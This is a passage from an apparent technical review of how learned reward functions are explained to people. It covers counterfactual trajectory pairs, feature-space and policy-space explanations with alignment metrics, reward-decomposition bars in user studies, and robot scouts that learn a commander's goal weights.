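A list of weights or gradients is hard to interpret for someone who has never seen the agent's features. An alternative is to show how the reward function scores concrete behaviour. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), Michaud, Gleave and Russell used saliency maps to look for flaws in a learned reward, and checked their findings with inputs they altered by hand. They warned that learned rewards can depend on spurious features. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024), Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert automated the search for informative alterations and applied it to whole sequences of actions.

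Each explanation pairs part of the agent's trajectory with an alternative that starts in the same state but continues with different actions. It also gives the average reward that the learned reward function assigns to each. In the paper's illustration, a car that drives straight receives +4 and a car that swerves towards the other lane receives +2. A viewer might conclude that the reward function penalises swerving, or that it penalises getting close to the other lane, and would need another pair to tell which.

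There are vastly more possible pairs than anyone could look at, so the method scores them on six criteria drawn from research on explanation:

| Criterion | What scores well |
|---|---|
| Validity | a large difference in reward between the two trajectories |
| Proximity | trajectories that are otherwise similar |
| Diversity | a pair unlike those already shown |
| State importance | a starting point where the agent strongly favours some actions over others |
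| Realisticness | an alternative that earns a high reward, so the agent might plausibly choose it |
| Sparsity | short trajectories |

The criteria conflict. For example, very similar trajectories rarely differ much in reward. The method therefore adds the six scores with adjustable weights and looks for the pair of trajectories with the highest total.

Its best generator adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a technique known from game-playing programs. From each state of the original trajectory, it builds a tree of alternative actions. To judge a branch, it plays random actions until the trajectory ends, scores the resulting pair and passes the score back up the tree. After ten trials, it takes the best action and continues from there. The highest-scoring pair across all starting states becomes the explanation. This takes about 15 seconds per pair, compared with 5 seconds for a simpler generator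 that deviates from the original path a few times and then follows the agent's policy.

Wehner and colleagues tested the pairs in a simulated burning building, a small grid where an agent earns 10 points for each of seven people it rescues and 1 point for each step it uses a fire extinguisher. A neural network learned a reward from 1,000 expert trajectories. A second network stood in for the human viewer. It received 46 handcrafted features of each trajectory, such as the number of people saved, and learned from 800 pairs to predict the rewards and the difference between them.

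On 600 new pairs drawn from all the generators, this proxy's predictions correlated with the actual rewards at no more than 0.60. The proxy learned most from the tree search's pairs, significantly less from the simpler generator's pairs (p < 0.001), and far less from randomly generated pairs. Wehner's master's thesis, *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions*, reports correlations of at least 0.95 when the test pairs came from the same generator as the training pairs. Wehner and colleagues suggest four possible reasons for the weaker predictions on the mixed pairs, namely too few examples, information lost in the 46 features, poor coverage of situations, and noise in the learned reward itself.

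### Movement and numbers in one message

These explanations combine implicit feedback with an explicit message. The original trajectory is ordinary behaviour that an observer could have watched anyway. The alternative is a hypothetical rollout that someone chose for her, and the two numbers show her part of the reward directly.

The numbers can add a great deal to what people learn from watching. Suppose the coffee robot loses 1 point for every step and nothing extra for passing over the laptop. Two steps over the laptop and two steps beside it both average −1, so people can tell from the equal scores that the laptop doesn't affect the reward. They couldn't tell this from the robot's path alone.

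But a viewer who improves after seeing such pairs may have learned from the original trajectory, the alternative or the rewards. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to show some people only the original, others both trajectories without rewards, and others both with rewards. The proxy can't stand in for people in this experiment because it trains on the rewards as labels and learns nothing without them. People could use what they already know to guess, without seeing rewards, that an agent heading for someone in a burning building is there to rescue them.

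### What a simulated person can establish

Both experiments show that the messages contain usable information. A tester who judges correctly can repair a reward with gradient explanations, and a network can learn something general from pairs of trajectories. Simulation is also an easy way to find bad explanations. If saliency maps ruin the car's reward even when the tester's feedback is exact, there is little reason to try them in that form on people.

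People may not extract the information even when it is available, as Lee and colleagues' experiment with rollouts showed. Going through the proxy's 800 pairs at one minute each would take a person more than 13 hours. She might need far fewer pairs because she already knows that rescuing people is good, but that knowledge could mislead her if she assumes that the robot's reward matches her own values.

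A network used as a proxy for people can even favour the wrong design. Wehner and colleagues found that giving more weight to short trajectories barely helped the network and sometimes seemed to hurt it. They caution that brevity may still matter for people, who can compare only a few features at once, whereas a network easily handles dozens. They also say their experiments don't prove that the explanations inform people, and they call for a user study.

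No such study of either method appears to have been published by October 2026, though some related work does involve people. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) cites controlled studies in which counterfactual explanations improved people's understanding of an agent's behaviour, but notes that researchers have applied such explanations to reinforcement learning only in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. These explanations concern why an agent chose an action, which is easier to check against the agent's behaviour than its reward is.

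In *CRED* (2026), participants chose between robot trajectories that the software had selected by counterfactual reasoning. They found these choices easier to evaluate and less mentally demanding. The instructions told them which trade-offs to make, so the researchers could compare the inferred reward with a known target. The study tests how well a robot picks its questions, but it provides little evidence about whether people can judge a statement of the robot's reward.

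*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) is closer to REVEALE's rounds of feedback. Its participants answer ten preference questions for each of two coffee-carrying tasks, and the study tests whether explanations that guide their answers help the robot recover the reward. Participants still choose between trajectories, so they do not have to do REVEALE's hardest step, deciding which of two attributions better matches what they want. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) also moves from simulation to human participants, who give a real robot arm new demonstrations after an explanation or a rollout.

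## Comparing ways of explaining a reward

Unlike a simulated tester, a person can't always use a message that contains the right information. In 2021, Sanneman and Shah proposed experiments to learn which messages work for people. Because every participant would get some explanation, the experiments address how a robot should explain its reward more directly than whether it should.

### Stating a reward and showing it

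Sanneman and Shah planned to test six kinds of explanation from their two families. Feature-space explanations state the reward, while policy-space explanations show what it leads to. For the coffee robot, they might look like this:

| Family | Explanation | What the owner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Feature space | Full reward | Every feature with its weight |
| Feature space | Feature subset | The most important features with their weights |
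| Feature space | Abstraction | Weights for broader concepts, such as "electronics" |
| Policy space | Trajectories | The best and worst routes across a desk |
| Policy space | Policy summary | Short clips of situations where the choice of action matters most |
| Policy space | Decomposed values | For each possible action, separate expected scores for path length and the laptop |

The full reward leaves nothing out, but a long list of weights is hard to reason about. The subset and the abstraction are shorter, but both can hide an error. Suppose the robot loses 5 points for each phone or tablet the cup passes over, but nothing for a laptop. A list of its two largest weights includes only the phone and the tablet, so the owner can't tell whether the robot ignores laptops or the list was too short to include them.

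An abstraction might replace the three devices with a single feature, the number of electronic devices the cup passes over. Sanneman and Shah planned to fit the weights of such features by regression, which here finds the weight that best reproduces the original reward. If the three devices turn up equally often and independently of one another, that weight is the average of the three devices' weights, about −3.3, and an owner who reads it will think her laptop is safe.

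A policy summary can miss the same error. To select its scenes, Sanneman and Shah chose a measure by Dan Amir and Ofra Amir, which treats a state as important if a wrong action there would cost a lot:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s. On the desk with the 2-metre path over the laptop and the 3-metre detour, the routes score −7 and −3 under the intended weights, so the importance is 4. With a laptop weight of 0, they score −2 and −3, and the importance is only 1. The robot that ignores laptops is therefore less likely to include this scene in its summary, although its owner needs to see it.

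Trajectories and policy summaries let people watch selected examples of behaviour, much like the highway scenes chosen by Huang and colleagues. Decomposed values add numbers to the behaviour, a combination that other researchers have tested separately. Comparing the two families therefore mostly means comparing a stated reward with selected examples of behaviour. The comparison is less informative about an owner who watches whatever the robot happens to do, because the scenes she sees may be more or less revealing than those in the summary.

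### Scoring what people understood

Each of the plan's four tests of reward understanding produces a score. In the free-response test, the researchers turn a participant's description of how the robot decides into a set H, which contains the features she mentioned and her comparisons of their weights, such as "the laptop counts more than path length". Her choices and weights in the feature sub-selection test produce the same kind of set. Both tests compare H with the corresponding set A for the agent:

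score = |H ∩ A| / |H ∪ A|

The top line counts the items that appear in both sets, and the bottom line counts the items that appear in at least one.

Suppose the robot's reward gives the most weight to the laptop, then to the tilt of the cup, then to path length. Its set has six items, made up of three features and three comparisons. A participant ranks the laptop first, path length second and speed third. She shares two features and one comparison with the robot, and the two sets together contain nine different items, so her score is 3/9, or 0.33. One wrong feature out of three lowers her score by two thirds because the comparisons that involve it don't match either.

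In the preference elicitation test, which asks for the robot's preferred trajectories, q_H contains a participant's answers and q_A the correct ones. Her score is the share she gets right:

score = |q_H ∩ q_A| / |q_A|

The 2021 formula for the best demonstration test, given earlier, divides a participant's regret by the best possible reward and subtracts the result from 1. When rewards are negative, a wrong answer can score higher than the correct one. Suppose the robot has the intended weights, so the detour scores −3, and the participant draws the straight path, which scores −7. Her regret is 4, so her score is 1 − 4/(−3), or 2.33, higher than the 1 she would get for the correct answer.

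Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, use a version that avoids the problem. It divides the regret of the participant's trajectory, ξᴴ, by the gap in reward between the best trajectory, ξ*, and the worst one, ξ⁻:

score = 1 − (R(ξ*) − R(ξᴴ)) / (R(ξ*) − R(ξ⁻))

If the worst trajectory is a 4-metre path over the laptop, which scores −9, the participant now gets 1 − 4/6, or 0.33.

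The 2021 plan also adds the first two scores into a feature-space total, the last two into a policy-space total, and all four into an overall score. A participant who knows the weights but plans badly can get the same overall score as one who predicts the robot well without knowing why it acts as it does.

### What happened when rewards got more complex

Besides the grid world and the route-planning task, Sanneman and Shah planned to use Lunar Lander, a computer game about landing a spacecraft. Participants would plan routes both with and without a second robot to monitor. Sanneman and Shah predicted that this extra task would reduce understanding with both families of explanation but wouldn't change which family worked better.

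They tested one part of this plan, the number of features in the reward, in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). When a reward had more features, participants understood it less well and reported a higher workload. Direct information about the reward was effective regardless of the number of features. Abstractions supported understanding better than every other approach except direct information.

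Two ways of stating the reward did better than showing selected behaviour. Direct statements remained effective with complex rewards, where Sanneman and Shah had expected showing behaviour to work better. These results are better evidence for explicit explanation than the simulations are, because people had to understand the messages.

Some of the advantage of stating a reward over showing it may come from the tests. In two of the four tests in the plan, people have to identify features and weights. Someone who has just read a list of these can pass by repeating it, while someone who has watched trajectories has to infer the answer. The other two tests are about trajectories, so someone who has read the weights has to do some planning to answer. The size of the advantage therefore depends partly on how much each kind of test counts.

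The 2021 plan also included a case that favors showing even more than a long list of features does. Sanneman and Shah thought showing would help most when people can't interpret the features, as can happen when a neural network learns them. A robot can demonstrate such a reward, but a list of its weights would mean nothing to most owners. The abstract of Sanneman's thesis doesn't list the interpretability of features among the variables in its experiments, so whether showing works best in this case remains an open question.

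### The price of a complete explanation

In the 2022 experiments, participants whose explanations covered all or nearly all of the reward reported a higher workload. When the reward was complex, participants given abstractions reported a lower workload and gave better subjective ratings. The same trade-off between completeness and workload appears across the thesis's whole series of experiments, including those in which participants had other tasks to do.

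Workload matters because people who receive too much information may process only some of it, or none. An owner who teaches a robot must also watch it, compare its reward with what she wants and decide what to demonstrate next. If she gets a complete list of weights after every demonstration, she may stop reading it. But Sanneman and colleagues cite studies in which more transparency reduced workload by giving people easier access to critical information, as well as studies in which it increased workload or had little effect.

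The thesis calls abstractions promising but warns that they must suit the domain, the context and the user. For example, the "electronics" weight of −3.3 shortens the message by grouping things that the owner thinks of as similar, but the robot treats those things very differently.

In the thesis, participants also rated scenarios with more agents more positively. Sanneman suggests that several agents with simple, separate plans may be easier to interpret than a few with complex plans. These ratings measure people's impressions, and people can find a plan pleasant to follow even if it serves the wrong reward.

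### Choosing what to leave out

Sanneman and colleagues looked for a way to generate abstractions automatically. They used the information bottleneck, a method that groups inputs so that the groups reveal as much as possible about some quantity of interest while retaining as little other detail as possible. It maximises

I(Y; Z) − β · I(X; Z)

In one of their tasks, X is a square on a grid, Y is the reward there, and Z is the group the explanation assigns the square to. I(Y; Z) measures how many bits of information the groups carry about the reward. I(X; Z), which the researchers call complexity, measures how many bits they carry about the individual squares. A larger β produces fewer, coarser groups.

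They also measured distortion, the average squared error from predicting each reward as its group's average. For example, suppose four squares have rewards of 1, 0.8, −0.8 and −1. Grouping the two positive squares and the two negative squares gives averages of 0.9 and −0.9 and a distortion of 0.01. Grouping 1 with −1 and 0.8 with −0.8 gives two averages of 0 and a distortion of 0.82. Both explanations have a complexity of 1 bit, but the second doesn't help anyone predict the rewards, because both groups have the same average.

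Unlike a hand-made "electronics" category, this method groups things with similar rewards, so it would put the phone with the tablet and the laptop with the bare desk. An owner who saw that grouping would have a good chance of noticing the error.

Two online experiments tested the explanations. In the first, participants planned a route across a 5 × 5 grid in which each square had a reward between −1 and 1. The rewards either fell smoothly with distance from the best square or were random. In the second, participants collected coloured samples whose value changed either smoothly or in steps with the amount of blue in the colour.

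The researchers excluded six of the 51 people who completed the grid experiment and two of the 47 who completed the colour experiment. Each participant saw one explanation for each of the two reward functions in their experiment, shown as a heat map with one to eight regions. Some maps grouped squares or colours by their reward, while others grouped them by something else, such as the column of the grid or the amount of red. This let the researchers vary distortion separately from complexity.

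After each explanation, participants ranked features by importance and produced their best route. They also answered the six questions of the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on workload. The table gives the correlations, with "n.s." marking those that were not statistically significant:

| Reward | Feature ranking and distortion | Best demonstration and distortion | Workload and complexity |
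|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, smooth | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (n.s.) |
| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colour, smooth | −0.47 | n.s. | 0.24 (n.s.) |
| Colour, stepped | −0.40 | n.s. | 0.18 (n.s.) |

Workload rose significantly with complexity in both experiments when the researchers combined the two rewards in each and allowed for differences between participants. Distortion still had no significant effect on demonstrations in the colour experiment (p = 0.12).

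The −0.97 correlation is less impressive than it looks. The ranking question asks for something close to what the heat map displays, and many of the high-distortion maps showed a pattern unrelated to the reward, so the correlation partly reflects that people can't learn a reward from a map of something else. It does confirm that people adopt what an explanation shows, even when it is wrong. Participants had no behaviour to check the explanation against, whereas an owner who also watches her robot might notice that its movements don't fit.

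The colour experiment is more informative about the step from weights to behaviour. In the grid experiment, the heat map covered the same squares on which participants drew their route. In the colour experiment, participants had to read the value of each colour from one display and apply it to samples on another. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that this extra step may be one reason better explanations didn't reliably lead to better routes. They also note that some participants found the best route by guessing, even with an uninformative map. If the extra step is the reason, it might be better for the coffee robot to colour the desk by reward than to print a list of weights.

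### Knowing the weights and predicting the behaviour

The split between rankings and routes matches the distinction between feature alignment and policy alignment. *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming* (Sanneman and Shah, 2023) applied factor analysis to its metrics, looking for a few underlying quantities that could explain why people's scores on different tests rise and fall together. The analysis found two factors, feature alignment and policy alignment. One factor would have been enough if a single ability lay behind all the scores.

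A person could rank the features correctly and still plan a different route from the robot's. Suppose the robot's weights are −1 for each metre and −5 for passing over the laptop, and a participant believes they are −1 and −1.1. She ranks the laptop above path length, as the robot does. Then she plans a route on a desk where the straight path is 2 metres long and the detour is 4. The straight path scores −3.1 by her weights and the detour scores −4, so she goes straight over the laptop. The robot would take the detour, because the straight path scores −7 by its weights.

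A participant can also name the wrong feature and still draw the right route every time. If the laptop's power cable always lies next to it, she may think the robot is avoiding the cable rather than the laptop. This mistake won't affect her routes until someone unplugs the laptop and the two are separated.

The policy-based metrics also had weaker loadings in the factor analysis, meaning that their scores depended less on the shared factor. Sanneman and colleagues think this is probably because it is hard to turn a reward into an optimal policy. A low score on a demonstration test can therefore come from a poor explanation or from poor planning, an ambiguity that Lee and colleagues' experiment also left unresolved.

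### Nobody corrected the reward

Participants in these experiments learned about a reward that the researchers had given the robot. Sanneman and Shah presented the comparison in 2021 as a first step towards supporting people who teach robots, but participants did not teach the robot in any of the experiments they describe. In the heat-map experiments, for example, participants answered questions about one explanation and moved on to the next, with no chance to change the reward. The 2022 letter and the thesis summarise the effects of explanations on understanding, workload and subjective ratings, but neither summary mentions participants correcting a robot's reward.

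Unlike these participants, a teacher already has a reward in mind and needs to find where the robot's differs from it. This could make a long explanation easier to use, since she can skim the weights that look right and stop at one that looks wrong, such as the laptop's. But she could also read her own wishes into a vague label such as "electronics" and overlook a difference. Participants with no reward in mind can't show either effect.

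Sanneman and Shah also chose to explain rewards from scratch. They excluded a 2019 technique by Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes that infers a person's reward from her actions and explains only what she seems to be missing. These shorter explanations might avoid much of the workload that came with complete ones. A robot that is still learning its owner's reward can't do exactly this, because it doesn't know which of its own weights are wrong.

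Sanneman and colleagues note that the metrics would also work after an agent has learned from a person. An owner could rank the features by how much she wants them to count, and the researchers could compare her ranking with the robot's weights before and after she corrects the robot.

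## Adding reward breakdowns to visible behaviour

Several studies of game-playing agents and simulated cars test reward decomposition, which splits the reward an agent expects from each action into its sources and shows each part as a bar. Unlike Sanneman and Shah's experiments, these studies include a group that watches the agent without an explanation.

### From one number to several bars

Many agents choose between actions by comparing their Q-values, the expected totals Q(s, a) introduced earlier. These totals show which action an agent prefers, but not why. Reward decomposition writes each total as a sum:

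Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₖ(s, a)

Each term counts the reward from one source only, and the agent learns each term separately. After taking action a, arriving in state s′ and selecting its next action a′, it updates every term:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α)Qᵢ(s, a) + α[Rᵢ(s, a) + γQᵢ(s′, a′)]

Here Rᵢ is the reward the agent has just received from source i, γ again discounts later rewards, and α controls how far one experience shifts the estimate. The agent still picks the action with the highest total. Researchers first split rewards this way to speed up learning, and only later showed the terms to people as bars.

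The coffee robot might show its owner the following values, which are invented for illustration:

| Action | Path length | Laptop | Spilled coffee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight over the laptop | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| Go around the laptop | −3 | 0 | −1 | −4 |

An owner who only sees the robot go straight might think it ignores laptops. The bars show that it does take the laptop into account, but not enough to outweigh the longer path and greater risk of a spill. If the laptop bar were −1.6 instead of −1, the robot would go around.

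But each bar multiplies a source's weight, which is how much it counts, by how much of that source the robot expects. A laptop bar of −1 could come from a weight of −1 and a laptop that is certain to be there. It could also come from a weight of −5 and a one-in-five chance of passing over the laptop, because the robot believes someone will probably move it before the cup arrives. The owner needs to correct the reward in the first case and the robot's forecast in the second.

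The method also needs a reward with separate, meaningful parts. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) notes that engineers have to design the agent and its reward function specifically for the method. *TalkToAgent* (2025) makes this easier by having a language model rewrite the reward function's code to return each part separately. But a reward that a neural network has learned from demonstrations has no such code to rewrite.

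### Four groups watching one agent

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course. The researchers built a simple strategy game in which the agent controls a tank and must attack one of up to four objects on each map. The agent gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its allies take damage.

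All four groups saw the same 14 decisions. The control group saw the map, the agent's action, its consequences and the score. A second group also saw bars showing six types of reward for every available action. A third saw saliency maps instead of bars, and the fourth saw both. The control group therefore came close to watching behaviour alone, although the score gave it some direct information about rewards, such as a 121-point rise when the agent destroyed a fort in the first decision.

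At each decision, participants clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and scored a point if they were right. They saw the action and any explanation of it only after predicting, so an explanation could help them only with later predictions. At the end, they described in writing how the agent made its choices. The researchers scored these descriptions on four ideas, each worth 25%: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies rather than allies, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added small bonuses for finer points and deducted a few points for mistakes.

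People who saw both bars and saliency maps wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005). Neither bars nor saliency maps alone produced a significant improvement. The two groups with bars, pooled together, wrote better descriptions than the two groups without (p = 0.012). But both pooled groups include people who saw saliency maps, so this result doesn't establish that bars alone improve on watching.

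The scoring also favoured people who saw the bars. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen bars, which display expected scores. That idea was worth a quarter of the marks, but it is true of almost any agent that learns from rewards, so someone could get those marks without knowing what this agent valued.

The bars did reveal that the agent predicted large penalties for harming allies even when it was attacking an enemy, which was nearly impossible to see in its behaviour. During training it had sometimes attacked at random, and its estimates still included penalties for future random attacks, though it no longer made them. Only eight participants noticed this. All eight had seen the bars, but most people who saw the bars missed it. The fault was in the agent's forecasts, not its reward function. Someone who read the bars as a statement of the reward might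 have concluded that the game punished harm to allies too heavily, and tried to fix the reward function.

No group was consistently best at predicting the agent's next action. Accuracy varied widely between decisions and didn't improve with practice. On three decisions, the control group did best and the group with both explanations did worst. The two groups with bars did best on three others involving an enemy tank, which the agent ignored unless it was the only enemy on the map.

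In the longer journal version, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Anderson and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear whether the bars helped people predict the agent. People who saw the bars found the task more mentally demanding than people who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007). Those who saw only bars were less likely than any other group to mention the current state of the game when justifying their predictions. They may have spent so long reading the bars that they paid less attention to the map, in which case an explanation can detract from watching the agent as well as add to it.

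### Choosing scenes and adding bars

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked whether people benefit more from reward bars or from a better choice of scenes. Half of the participants saw scenes that software selected as important, using measures like Amir and Amir's, described earlier. The other half saw scenes sampled at random from the agent's runs. Within each half, some people saw reward bars and others didn't.

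The group that saw random scenes without bars is a reasonable stand-in for people watching the agent ordinarily, because common situations are the most likely to appear in a random selection. Septon and colleagues drew several random sets, ten for one task and five for the other, so that the baseline didn't depend on one draw.

One study used four simulated cars on a highway, with different rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and driving in the right-hand lane. The other used three agents playing Pacman, which differed in how much they valued ordinary pills, power pills and ghosts. After exclusions, 127 people took part in the highway study and 159 in the Pacman study. For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent prioritised, or that it was indifferent, and their score was the proportion they got right.

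Adding reward bars improved scores in both studies, whether the scenes were random or selected (p < 0.02 in each highway comparison and p < 0.001 in Pacman). Scores were higher for random scenes with bars than for selected scenes without them. Selecting the scenes helped only in Pacman, and only when people had no bars (p = 0.002).

For one car, which earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, the paper gives the proportion of correct answers in every group:

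| Scenes | Without bars | With bars |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Selected | 0.26 | 0.55 |

Bars raised the score by 0.26 with random scenes and 0.29 with selected ones. Selecting the scenes raised it by 0.08 without bars and 0.11 with them. For this car, the two effects roughly add up, and the effect of the bars is much larger. The estimates are imprecise, however, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.69 for the best group. Septon and colleagues also present this car as an example of the combination helping, but across all the cars, selecting the scenes made no significant difference once people had bars.

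A design flaw makes the benefit of the bars hard to interpret. People without bars watched short videos, while people with bars saw a still image from the middle of each video. Septon and colleagues used still images because bars change from moment to moment and take time to read. So the study shows that a still image with bars can work better than a video, but not how much bars add to a video. The benefit might be larger if people had both, or smaller if they found it hard to follow the bars and the movement together.

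Another problem with the Pacman result is that the bars showed people some of the evidence used to determine the correct answers. The reward values alone don't show what an agent prefers. A maze contains many ordinary pills and few ghosts, so an agent may mainly pursue pills even if each one is worth little. The researchers therefore worked out the correct answers from the agent's actions and its Q-values, which the bars display. The highway result is more convincing because its correct answers follow directly from the reward values.

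### What a comparison without a combined group misses

An owner who can already watch her robot needs to know how much better she would understand it if she also had an explanation. That improvement is the score with both sources minus the score with behaviour alone. A study that gives some people only behaviour and others only an explanation measures which source works better by itself. The explanation could do worse than behaviour in such a study and still add a lot when people have both.

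Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, show how misleading a contest of this kind can be. They tested bars together with videos of what a simulated car would have done if it had started with its second-best action. The video shows the actual car and the hypothetical one moving apart over the next seven steps. As before, people had to work out which of two rewards the car cared about more. The 115 participants in the main study got these proportions right:

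| What people saw of the behaviour | Without bars | With bars |
|---|---|---|
| Selected scenes only | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Actual and alternative paths | 0.42 | 0.64 |

The group shown bars scored 0.45 and the group shown alternative paths scored 0.42, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.22). The group shown both scored significantly higher than either (p < 0.001 for both comparisons), so the two explanations complement each other. Without the combined group, a designer might have concluded that either explanation would do.

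The table also allows an estimate of the interaction, which is how much the value of one source depends on having the other. Bars added 0.14 for people who saw only the selected scenes and 0.22 for people who saw the alternative paths, a difference of 0.08. Amitai and colleagues don't report a test of this difference, and some of it may come from the bars themselves, because the group with bars alone saw them only for the action the car took, while the combined group saw them for both actions. Similarly, a coffee robot's owner who saw only the top row of its table would learn that going straight loses 1 point for the laptop, but not that going around loses more for distance and spills.

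In a second study, 49 participants used all three explanations and again did best with the combination (0.63, compared with 0.48 for bars and 0.40 for alternative paths), yet 26 of them ranked it last. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that researchers should measure how explanations change what people do, because many studies rely on participants' own ratings.

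In a more recent experiment, *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained Pacman agents to pursue four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. One hundred participants then tried to identify the goals from different kinds of explanation. They were right 53.0% of the time when they watched a video of the agent in a similar situation and 34.9% when they saw a forecast of its rewards over the next 40 time steps, compared with 25% for guessing. No group received both kinds of explanation together.

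The forecast gave people less information about the agent's goal than bars do, which may explain why watching seemed to win here, whereas Septon and colleagues found that bars beat video. The forecast used a method related to *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024), which splits expected reward by when it arrives instead of where it comes from. People could see that the agent expected a reward in ten steps, but not whether it would come from a dot or a ghost. In 50.5% of cases, they identified the agent that was trying to lose a life, because it was the only one with negative rewards, but they did little better than chance on the other three.

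Even this weak forecast might have helped people who had also seen the video. Of the 100 answers that video viewers gave about the agent trying to lose a life, 21 said it was trying to survive. An agent trying to survive would expect positive rewards, so the negative forecast would have ruled that answer out. Nobody saw both the video and the forecast, so the experiment can't show whether people would have drawn that conclusion.

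### The agents had finished learning

In all these studies, the agents' rewards and policies were fixed before participants saw them, so the scores measure reward understanding, not reward alignment. For example, the eight people who noticed the tank's excessive aversion to harming allies could describe the fault but had no way to correct it.

Better understanding doesn't always lead to better decisions. *GANterfactual-RL* showed people images of how a scene would have to change for an agent to act differently. The images helped people understand the agents' strategies, but didn't help them choose suitable agents for particular tasks.

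A teacher also needs to see how uncertain a robot is about its weights, which bars that work for a finished agent may not show. If the robot calculates its bars from average weights, they leave out this uncertainty, and its behaviour may not show it either.

*Asking Smarter Questions* uses a similar crossed design with a robot that is still learning, varying both the explanation and the robot's prior belief.

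## Robot scouts that explain their proposals

An explanation can improve an agent's learned reward only if the agent is still learning and the person can respond. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) met both conditions. Its simulated robots explained their plans while learning a person's goals, and the researchers compared them with robots that showed the same kind of plans without giving reasons. The researchers measured how well the robots learned the goals and how well people knew what the robots had learned.

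### One commander, three scouts and four goals

The participant plays a commander whose three robot scouts must cross a 20 × 20 tile map from a base in one corner to a destination in the opposite corner. Tiles stay hidden until a scout comes close. The scouts can pursue four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices that may be bombs, exploring tiles and collecting gold bricks. These goals conflict, since a detour to pick up gold takes time.

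Each goal has a weight that only the commander knows, and the four weights add up to 1. Yuan and colleagues wrote seven sets of weights and gave each participant one at random. Four sets have a single dominant goal, two have two equally important goals, and one gives weight to everything except gold. The scouts start with a weight of 0.25 for every goal.

In each round of communication, every scout proposes a route and the commander accepts or rejects it. The scout follows an accepted route as far as obstacles allow. If she rejects the route, the scout plans a new one using the updated weights and sets off without asking again. If scouts asked again, she could keep rejecting routes until she got the one she wanted, and they would never have to rely on what they had learned.

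Yuan and colleagues tracked the commander's true weights, the scouts' estimate of them, and what the commander believed that estimate to be. Suppose the true weight of time is 0.7, the scouts estimate it at 0.4, and the commander thinks they estimate it at 0.6. The gap between 0.7 and 0.4 is a failure of reward alignment, and the gap between 0.4 and 0.6 is a failure of reward understanding. This commander would think the scouts had nearly learned the weight when their estimate was still off by 0.3.

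### What an answer tells the scouts

The scouts first take the commander's answer literally, as a judgement of the route. They assume that she accepts route τ with probability

P(accept) = exp(β₁ θ·f(τ)) / [exp(β₁ θ·f(τ)) + exp(β₁ θ·f(¬τ))]

Here θ is the scouts' current set of weights, f(τ) measures how well plans that include the route achieve each goal, and f(¬τ) does the same for plans without it. β₁ measures how reliably she chooses the better option. The scouts then shift their weights to make her actual answer more likely. For a single route, the update simplifies to

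θ ← θ + ηβ₁ · (m − P(accept)) · (f(τ) − f(¬τ))

where m is 1 if she accepts and 0 if she rejects, and η sets the size of the step. With three routes, the scouts add up the three shifts. They also keep the weights positive and make sure they still add up to 1.

In a simpler game with two goals, for example, the scouts might give time a weight of 0.7 and exploration 0.3. A scout proposes a route that gains one unit of time and loses one unit of exploration compared with the alternatives. With β₁ = 1, the scouts estimate a 60% chance that the commander will accept it. With η = 0.1, an acceptance raises the weight of time to 0.74 and a rejection lowers it to 0.64.

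Now suppose her true weights are 0.6 for time and 0.4 for exploration. The route suits her, so on its merits she should accept it. But accepting would move the scouts' weight on time to 0.74, further from 0.6, while rejecting would bring it to 0.64. If she cares more about teaching the scouts than about this route, she should reject it.

The scouts allow for this with a second, pragmatic reading, which considers why she gave this answer and not another. With three routes she has eight possible combinations of answers. The scouts work out the weights θₘ that each combination m would produce under the literal reading, and assume that she chooses between them with probability

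Q(m) ∝ exp(−β₂ ‖θₘ − θ*‖²)

where θ* is her true set of weights and β₂ measures how strongly she favours the most instructive answer. The closer an answer would bring the scouts to her true weights, the more likely she is to give it. This resembles the pragmatic robot of Fisac and colleagues.

The scouts don't know θ*, so they use the weights from the literal reading instead and take a second, pragmatic step from there. In the example, with β₂ = 1, this step lowers the weight of time from 0.64 to 0.63. For a single route, the pragmatic reading only makes the literal shift larger. With three routes, it can also change how much each answer counts relative to the others.

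All the scouts in the experiment used both readings, so the results can't show what the second one contributed. Evidence for the second reading comes from simulations in Yuan's 2022 doctoral thesis, *Communicative Learning*, in which a learner that took a cooperative teacher's intentions into account learned substantially better than one that ignored them.

The example also shows why a teacher might need to know the learned reward. Rejecting the route is the better lesson only because the scouts already overvalue time. If they gave time a weight of 0.5, accepting the route would be better, because it would raise that weight towards 0.6. A commander who is wrong about the scouts' weights can therefore teach them the wrong thing even if she judges the route correctly.

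### Proposals as behaviour

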